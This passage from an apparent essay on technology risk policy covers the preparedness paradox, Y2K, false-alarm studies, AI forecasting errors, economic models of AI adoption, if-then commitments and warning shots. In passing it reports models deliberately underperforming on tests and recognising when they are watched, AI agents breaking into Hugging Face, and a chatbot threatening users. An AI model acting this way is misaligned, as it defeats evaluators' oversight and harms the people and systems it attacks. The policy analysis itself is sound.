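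The explanation is either that the repairs worked or that there was never much to repair. Successful prevention looks just like a false alarm, since no disaster happens in either case. This is called the preparedness paradox. Officials who prevent a disaster may then be blamed for wasting money. People who spent a fortune on a danger that never existed can also use the paradox as an excuse, by claiming that the spending worked.

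One way to find out which explanation is right is to look at people who didn't prepare, as the Australian economist John Quiggin did for Y2K in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy worked only on critical systems, which most advocates of a serious effort considered inadequate. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Eastern Europe and poorer countries mostly ignored the problem. Yet Quiggin found that the European countries that had done little had no significant failures, and that unprepared small businesses and schools had hardly any trouble.

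Quiggin also thinks the evidence was good enough before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their computers were already handling dates in 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This reasoning is a little too simple, since some of those systems had worked in 1999 because somebody had repaired them, and the early start of the financial year didn't test factory controllers. But the lack of reported failures should at least have made people less frightened, and it didn't.

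The main reply is that countries like Italy benefited from other people's spending. If an American company repaired its accounting software, customers in Milan got the repaired version too. Late starters could also learn from early ones which equipment needed checking. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the official story, in which engineers had to inspect huge numbers of individual devices. He adds that if waiting for others to do the work was so effective, Australia should have waited too.

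His answer is a strong criticism of Australia's spending, an estimated A$12 billion. It is a weaker criticism of the whole effort, because some country had to repair the common software first. The free-riding argument therefore justifies a good deal of early spending by software makers and their largest customers, but not a separate inspection of every lift and fax machine in every rich country.

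The Y2K bug was also a real fault. In *Y2K aftermath*, Robin Guenier compares the spending to fire insurance and says the true risk was always errors in business systems, not falling aeroplanes. Guenier ran the task force that had warned people against travelling to Italy, and Quiggin had called the scare overblown in 1999, so both were defending their own records. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, points to the Gambia, which had major problems on the night. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated ages because of the bug and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of American companies had reported Y2K faults, almost none of which the public noticed.

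These facts are consistent if repairing some systems was worth far more than repairing others. Checking a hospital's or a bank's main computers was probably worth the money. For most other systems, Quiggin's alternative was to "fix on failure", as people do with other software faults. By the expected-loss test, the first few billion dollars removed most of the risk and the rest removed very little, a difference that is hidden when Y2K spending is judged as a whole.

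Quiggin attributes the excess mostly to incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would save the company some money if she was right but take the blame if she was wrong. It was safer to argue for checking everything, because if nothing happened the manager could say that the checks had worked. Fear of lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries. Afterwards, nobody had much reason to review the effort. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

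The test that worked for Y2K can't be used for the ozone treaty, because there is no second Earth that kept using CFCs to compare with ours. But scientists know how chlorine destroys ozone and can measure both directly, whereas Y2K had no such quantity to measure. In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. This result comes from a model, but other scientists can check the model against real measurements every year.

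### Four false alarms out of 88

Four famous cases can't show how often scares turn out to be false. The best-known attempt to count is Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and concluded that only four really were. Hansen and Tickner later retold the study for the European Environment Agency, with a full list of cases, which breaks down like this:

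| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | **4** | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease.

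Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this doesn't show that a new warning has a 95% chance of being right, because the study sampled disputed warnings. Its cases came from searches for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation supplied most of them. The list leaves out warnings that nobody ever disputed and alarms that everyone has forgotten, and it doesn't include recombinant DNA.

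The definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low. An alarm counts as false only if regulators acted on it and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk didn't exist. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases don't count either. If all of them turned out to be harmless, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list.

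There are doubts about the "real" cases too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study treats highly uncertain risks as real even when nobody has demonstrated harm, for example by taking regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The study lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but that goes well beyond their evidence. Their count does show that lists of past false alarms are unreliable, since even theirs, compiled largely from critics' favourite examples, includes real hazards such as acid rain, second-hand smoke and damage to the ozone layer. To learn how often new warnings are right, someone would have to record warnings as people make them and check all of them later. Nobody has done this for long enough to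 help with AI.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

AI has its own short history of scares. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

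Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University built their own version and put it online for anyone to use. No wave of fake news followed, so the preparedness paradox probably doesn't explain the lack of harm. OpenAI's delay probably prevented little, though it also held researchers up for nine months at most.

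The fear about GPT-2 was premature more than wrong, since later and much better models do write spam, phishing messages and propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models, none of which seemed to have gained many more readers as a result. It would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-2 that fluent text generators are harmless, because the evidence was about one weak model.

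The next big fear was that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, would decide the 2024 elections. This fear was reasonable. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and his party lost. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. That month, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years.

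Governments and companies responded quickly. American regulators ruled in February that robocalls with AI voices were illegal, and 20 technology companies promised to work against deceptive election content. California passed a law against election deepfakes in September, but a federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech.

The deepfakes mattered much less than people had feared. Meta, the owner of Facebook, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write *AI Snake Oil*, looked at 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

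The precautions probably don't explain this, since many deepfakes got through and still had little visible effect. More likely, changing someone's vote is hard even with a convincing fake recording. But neither Meta's figure nor the 78 cases measured votes. A fake that moved a close election by half a percentage point could easily have gone unnoticed, and the tools of 2024 are now out of date.

### Forecasts that were too slow

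In both of those scares, people expected harm sooner than it came. Forecasters of AI's abilities have recently made the opposite mistake, expecting progress later than it came. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term dangers with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%.

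It happened in July 2025, when systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. One surprise doesn't prove much, since roughly one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen if the forecasts are sound. But the same forecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the four mistakes weren't independent. They look more like one large mistake about how fast the technology was moving.

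The superforecasters were also less worried than the experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. Their mistaken forecasts about AI and mathematics weaken that estimate a little, since very capable AI now looks closer than they assumed. But the institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term, and the risk of extinction depends on much more than how well AI performs on exams.

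In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It had asked when AI would outdo even very good professionals (the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The olympiad is a reason to allow for a much earlier arrival when using these dates.

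It is hard to predict from AI's test results when it will change a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Radiologists do other work too, and hospitals change slowly. The record so far suggests that forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests, and sometimes overestimated how quickly it would then change the world. A disaster could require only that AI has the ability, since someone using it to attack a computer network wouldn't have to wait for institutions to adopt it.

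### What the better responses had in common

The responses to recombinant DNA and ozone look well judged in hindsight, and those to swine flu and Y2K less so. GPT-2's staged release belongs with the better ones, if only because it was cheap. They differ in a few ways that could matter for AI:

| Response | Could people reverse it? | Did it include planned revisions? | Could they measure the danger? |
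|---|---|---|---|
| **DNA guidelines** | Yes | Yes, from 1978 | Partly, by testing altered bacteria |
| **Ozone treaty** | Mostly | Yes, at least every four years | Yes |
| **Swine flu vaccinations** | They could stop, but not undo an injection | No | Yes, by watching for outbreaks |
| **Y2K repairs** | No, once they had spent the money | No | Partly, during 1999 |
| **GPT-2's staged release** | Yes, until the full release | Yes, at each stage | Partly, by looking for misuse |

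Being able to measure a danger didn't guarantee that policy would respond to the measurements. In 1976 American officials watched closely for swine flu and found none, but they kept vaccinating because nothing in the plan depended on what they found. The ozone treaty did better because governments had agreed in advance to review the measurements and reconsider. Being able to reverse a decision didn't guarantee that it would be reversed, either. Japan could have restarted most of its reactors soon after the Fukushima accident, but many stayed shut for years.

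Planned revision seems the most promising of the three, but the evidence for it is thin. Excluding GPT-2, there are four older cases, two of which went well. A feature present in two of the four purely by chance has a one-in-six chance of matching the two that went well. Someone who checks ten unrelated features of this kind has an 84% chance of finding at least one that seems to explain all four outcomes.

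The time available, rather than the revision of rules, may also explain the good results. Ozone loss built up over decades, and biologists could control how fast their experiments went, so there was time to revise the rules. Flu officials had until the next winter, and the Y2K deadline was fixed. If slow dangers allow both careful revision and good results, a revision clause might not help much against a fast danger. This is a worry for AI because developers replace their models every few months, while the ozone treaty's reviews came every four years.

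In all of these cases, people also took a warning seriously. By contrast, people ignored warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol for too long, and the harm went on for decades. The European Environment Agency filled most of two volumes with such cases. When it prepared the first, it asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received none that it considered suitable.

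## Acting early or waiting for evidence

In 1976 American officials began vaccinating people before anyone knew whether a flu pandemic was coming, and in hindsight they should have waited longer. Governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty after the first warning about the ozone layer, which in hindsight was too slow. The expected-loss test doesn't help much with timing because it compares acting with not acting and leaves out the option of deciding later. Whether to wait depends largely on what people will learn in the meantime and whether they can undo a mistake.

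### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a new technology is worth 100 to society if it is harmless, which is 90% likely, and costs society L if it is harmful. Deploying it now has an expected value of:

**0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × L = 90 − 0.1L**

Society could instead spend a year testing the technology. Suppose for the moment that the tests would reveal the truth. If the technology is harmless, the delay costs 10, because people go without it for a year. If it is harmful, society never deploys it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth:

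**0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81**

Waiting is better if L is more than 90. At L = 200, for example, deploying now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 81. The difference of 11 is the option value of waiting, which is what society gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more.

This assumes that nobody can stop the harm once it starts. If the first users in effect tested the technology, and society could notice the harm early and withdraw the technology at a total loss of 20, deploying now would be worth 90 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is better than waiting.

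It also assumes that the year is informative. If the tests teach nothing, society faces the same gamble a year later, with a year's benefits gone. Waiting is then worth 9 less than deploying now, however large L is. (If L is more than 900, the best choice is never to deploy the technology.)

Real tests fall in between. If they detect a harmful technology only half the time, waiting is better only when L is more than 180. If they detect it one time in ten, waiting is never the best choice, because any L large enough to justify the delay would also make the technology not worth deploying at all. The detection rate matters for AI because METR's reviewers weren't confident that even Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

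Attempts to stop harm early are also less reliable than the simple case assumes. Suppose an attempt limits the loss to 20 when it works but fails completely one time in ten. Deploying now is better only if L is below 720. If L is 10,000, the attempt would have to work more than 99% of the time for deploying now to be better. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so we can't assume that a developer will notice in time.

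A rule that is hard to repeal also closes off options. Suppose a law bans deployment during the year of testing, and there is a 50% chance that legislators will never lift the ban, even after the tests show that the technology is harmless. Waiting is then worth 40.5 instead of 81, and it is better than deploying now only if L is more than 495. This is a realistic worry about a halt to AI development, since Congress took more than 60 years to repeal the Glass–Steagall Act.

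Doing nothing can also close off options. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that a government that acts too late may no longer be able to govern the technology meaningfully. They conclude that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, whether or not they end up needing it.

### Learning in the laboratory or from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a much fuller version of this problem, in which an economy can adopt AI in some sectors before others. AI makes output grow faster, but it may also cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors already using AI will be unable to switch back.

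In their numerical example, the chance that AI will ever cause a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using AI are then stuck with it, and each suffers damage of one to five times its output. Every year without a disaster is a little good news, so after t quiet years the chance that one is still to come is:

**0.2 × e^(−0.05t) / (0.2 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)**

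In one economic model, a sector should adopt AI once the extra output outweighs the risk of getting stuck with a harmful technology, so the least dangerous sectors go first. If AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the model implies that only about 3% of sectors should have adopted it after 20 years, and about three-quarters after 40.

More powerful AI should spread more slowly if a disaster would do more damage than the value of what AI produces. When AI raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. One reason is that more capable AI does more damage if things go wrong. The other is that with faster growth, more of the total benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. If the possible damage is smaller than the value of what AI produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

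In this model, companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use more heavily in riskier sectors, or creating a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors use it freely while the others wait until a set date.

The 40 or 60 years are only illustrative. The 20% is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. AI has spread much faster than is optimal in their model. When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week.

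Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few people use AI, which they say is a simplification. The economist Joshua Gans objects to this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harm only by using the technology, and discover it sooner the more they use it.

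This difference can change whether society should adopt AI or wait. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year and there is a 40% chance that it also does 30 of damage a year. In the first year society should expect to lose 2 (10 − 0.4 × 30). But a year of full use reveals whether AI does the damage. There is a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case society keeps using it and gains 10 in the second year, so the expected gain that year is 6. Over the two years, adopting AI is worth 4 and waiting is worth nothing, since society learns nothing by waiting.

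If nobody can undo the adoption, the second year also brings a 40% chance of a further net loss of 20, which lowers the expected total from 4 to −4. A smaller trial would reduce the loss but also provide less information, and with these figures no trial is worth running. If the chance of harm were 35%, it would be worth adopting AI in a little under half of the economy first.

Gans's general results below use a world in which nobody learns anything as their baseline. An optimist is someone who, on present evidence, expects AI to do more good than harm.

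| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn from use** | Adopt faster | Optimists should adopt more slowly; mild pessimists should adopt a little, in order to learn |
| **People learn in the laboratory** | No change | Optimists should adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

The two papers disagree less about economics than about how people find out that AI is harmful. The evidence on that question differs from one danger to another. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Harms like these support Gans's view, and a company can usually withdraw a chatbot that causes them. Project Syndicate's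 *The Right Way to Regulate AI* accordingly recommends small experiments over a pause.

Testers can learn much more in advance about whether a model can break into computers or help someone design a pathogen. A mistake with such a model may also be permanent, because nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes more sense for these dangers. A government could reasonably let tutoring software spread quickly while requiring long testing before anyone releases the weights of a model with strong hacking skills.

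Neither paper covers harm that comes before adoption, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The dispute over evidence

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises because scientists can't yet explain or reliably predict what AI systems do, and because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse, because rules can go out of date before they take effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

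Some people want strong evidence before the government does anything drastic. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, he called for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to first understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In an essay the same year, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

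*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence can become a way to delay action. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while their products continued to cause harm. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

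Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence about AI is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court. An unprecedented failure also leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

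Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules at once, since those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. California and New York have since passed laws that require incident reports.

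The argument is strong, but its choice of examples is weaker. The danger was real with tobacco and fossil fuels, and an opponent could pick swine flu as a counterexample. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Those five should have disclosed the ties, but their failure to do so doesn't make the essay's argument wrong.

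Process rules can be expensive. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, for example, cost large companies millions of dollars each. A developer that spends hundreds of millions on training a single model could easily afford that, but a small company might not be able to. Reports can also overwhelm the officials who read them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

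Bommasani and colleagues have since moved closer to their critics. In 2025 they recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers. They also acknowledged that people have misused calls for evidence to justify doing nothing.

Both groups therefore want governments to start producing evidence now. In the model above, this makes the year of waiting informative. A government that waits without requiring any tests or reports is close to the case in which it learns nothing from the year, and it can't claim to be prudent. The two groups still disagree about how much evidence governments should have before imposing an expensive restriction, such as a limit on the computing power companies may use.

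Newsom's record illustrates the disagreement. He recommended a power to shut models down two years after his veto, following a series of attacks by AI agents. Someone who prefers to wait could say he was right to change his mind when the evidence changed. But California had no such power when the attacks happened, and this was tolerable only because they did limited damage.

### If-then commitments

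If-then commitments are meant to avoid the choice between acting early and waiting. People agree beforehand on a condition, called the trigger, and a company or government promises to take a stated measure if it occurs. For example, a government could have planned to store the 1976 flu vaccine and use it only if a second outbreak occurred.

Many AI developers have published commitments of this kind, in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies issued or updated one in 2025. In the versions they reviewed, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model that reached its "critical" level of danger until its safeguards were good enough. Meta promised not to release a model that it rated "high" and to stop developing one that it rated "critical".

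An important political advantage of the approach is that someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in fifty can sign the same commitment, because the second person doesn't expect to have to act on it soon. The approach can also work when the evidence is unclear, as it did when developers added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025.

However, a trigger is only useful if people can agree that it has occurred. Most of the frameworks describe the danger in words, such as a model that could "meaningfully" help a novice make a weapon. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, they rarely set a numerical limit on the risk. In November METR still couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and a trigger that stays in doubt for months won't force anybody to act quickly.

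Waiting for evidence is difficult partly because dangerous abilities are hard to measure. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have deliberately done worse on tests than they could. A test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The time between tests matters too, because an ability that doubles every six months will quadruple between annual tests. A company that tests once a year would have to set its trigger for safeguards at a quarter of the dangerous level, or lower still if the safeguards take months to build.

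Commercial pressure is probably the hardest weakness to fix. The same company sets the trigger, runs the tests and decides whether to act on the results, and it may lose customers if it delays. Few outsiders have checked whether companies keep to their frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same threshold without them. The reason is that one careful company that stops while its rivals carry on may not make the world much safer. But if every company had the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

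Mengesha also cites experiments in which people could avert a shared climate disaster by contributing enough money between them. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. AI developers who disagree about where the danger begins may likewise fail to cooperate.

Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of emergency plans. An authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action and what they would do. Some might have to post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act, which would make ignoring a trigger expensive. Companies would at least know one another's plans before a crisis. But someone independent would have to confirm that a trigger had occurred before a bond could be forfeited,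 so the registry would still need better tests and access to the companies' evidence. A law could also make triggers binding, as some pending American bills would.

### Relying on a warning shot

Many people assume that governments will act on catastrophic AI risk only after a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger before it arrives. Some even hope for one. Relying on a warning shot is the riskiest form of learning by doing. In the first model, it means counting on the initial harm being 20 rather than L.

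*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay from August 2025, argues that a clear warning of catastrophic AI risk may never come. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development. In their view, an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's, would not do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence could. Weak systems may do nothing alarming enough to change people's minds, and a system strong enough to defeat humanity wouldn't reveal itself with a clumsy attempt.

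The break-in at Hugging Face is partial evidence against this, because it shows that AI systems can cause visible trouble well before they can cause a catastrophe. But the next, more dangerous stage may not be visible, especially if models get better at recognising when someone is watching them.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then insist on building even more capable systems to defend against the next one. This kind of mistake has happened before. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to overthrow. After Covid-19, governments did not agree on a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists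 were still arguing about whether the pandemic had begun in a laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from their failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did work out what the agents were after, but they needed access to OpenAI's records to do so, and they couldn't examine the agents' motives directly, as NASA could examine the wiring.

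Others think that no warning shot is necessary. Concern about AI has grown for years without a catastrophe, and politicians may take the danger more seriously once they realise that it threatens them personally. Supporters of this view point to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But those governments' first response was to build the bomb, and a politician convinced that AI will be enormously powerful may likewise decide to get it before anyone else does.

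Some past technology scares led to action before a disaster. Biologists paused their recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been hurt, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Both measures required fairly small sacrifices. Reporting duties and outside testing for AI are similar enough that governments should be able to introduce them without a disaster first. A long halt to AI development would require a far larger sacrifice, and past experience gives less reason to expect one without a shock.

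Even those who expect a warning shot have reason to prepare for it, because governments tend to respond with whatever proposals are ready, as Congress did when it passed the drug law of 1938. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises having people in governments who already know what they want to do.

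## What preparedness buys and why it is underfunded

Keeping trained people, plans and equipment ready costs money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. For floods, hurricanes and pandemics, economists mostly find that the benefits are several times the cost, but governments still spend little until a disaster has happened.

### How to calculate the return

Economists usually express the return as a benefit–cost ratio: the losses a measure would avoid, times their probability, divided by its cost. In the symbols of the expected-loss test, this is:

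**e × p × L / C**

A measure is worth its cost if its benefit-cost ratio is above 1. The $1 billion programme in the earlier example, which removes a fifth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss, has a ratio of 2 if the risk is 0.1% and 100 if it is 5%. The cost should include both construction and upkeep, as it does in the National Institute of Building Sciences' (2018) calculations.

The institute's *Mitigation Saves* (2019) gives averages for several ways of protecting American buildings and infrastructure from natural hazards. The dollar figures are rounded, so they don't divide exactly:

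| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopting up-to-date building codes** | $1 billion a year | $13 billion a year | 11:1 |
| **Federal grants for protective works** | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6:1 |
| **Building to a higher standard than the code** | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | 4:1 |
| **Strengthening existing buildings** | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4:1 |
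| **Strengthening utilities and transport** | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4:1 |

The measures with the highest ratios don't always produce the largest gains. Strengthening existing buildings has one of the lowest ratios in the table, but it would leave society about $1.7 trillion better off.

### The fifteen-dollar estimate

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used data from American counties to test whether those that had received more federal preparedness money later suffered less damage, controlling for lasting differences between counties. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle.

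Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it was about $49 million. One per cent of the preparedness spending was about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. A flood wall keeps working after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation. This brought the total to about $15 for each dollar spent.

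Allowing only for statistical error in the 0.105%, the true saving could be from about $3 to $27 per dollar. Even $3 would be a good return. But the estimate is an average, and governments probably do the most urgent projects first. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project would save less.

### What voters reward

From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparing for natural disasters and $3.05 billion on relief after them. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents for every dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to one cent before the 2004 election, or five cents including grants to fire departments that were mostly about terrorism.

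Healy and Malhotra think voters are part of the reason preparedness is underfunded. When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris.

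Survey and referendum results suggest that voters support disaster prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They found that 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. The survey also asked about imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention won a governor more than three times as much support as spending more on relief. In real referendums from 1990 to 2022, voters approved nine of 11 disaster-prevention measures, which is about the usual success rate.

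The two results are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent. Real voters seldom learn who paid for a flood wall, though a family that gets a relief cheque knows roughly whom to thank. Officials may also misread the public, since Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Because of the preparedness paradox, a politician who prevents a disaster may get blamed for wasting money. Someone who funds the monitoring of AI systems would have the same problem, because the public wouldn't see the attacks that monitoring prevented.

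### Spare vaccine factories

Large pandemics are too rare to study by comparing counties, so Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, built a model. They used data on epidemics since 1600 to estimate what share become very large, and the most recent 20 years of data to estimate how often epidemics occur now. They estimate that the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 is about 1% a year. They expect pandemics to cost the world an average of about $700 billion a year in deaths, lost output and lost schooling.

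They then considered building spare vaccine factories in advance, for $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards. The factories could supply 70% of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for a pandemic before building. Compared with waiting, the programme would bring $539 billion in extra benefits for $35 billion in extra costs, or about 15 to 1. The match with Healy and Malhotra's figure is a coincidence, since the hazards and methods have almost nothing in common.

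The model's average return can also be misleading, because each additional dollar brings a smaller net gain. A programme half the size, with $30 billion up front, would still bring a net gain of $303 billion. The second $30 billion adds $201 billion, and adding another $201 billion takes a further $53 billion. The net gain per up-front dollar therefore falls from about $10 to $7 and then to $4.

Preparing now is better than waiting unless pandemics are about 20 times rarer than the model assumes. This doesn't depend on a treaty, because the United States would gain an estimated $61 billion by running a programme for its own population alone.

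Drug companies won't build enough spare capacity by themselves. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. Glennerster and colleagues also cite a 2022 report that companies were already closing some of the capacity they had built for Covid-19.

### Panic and neglect

Public-health experts call this pattern "panic and neglect". A disease frightens governments into spending, and they cut back when it recedes.

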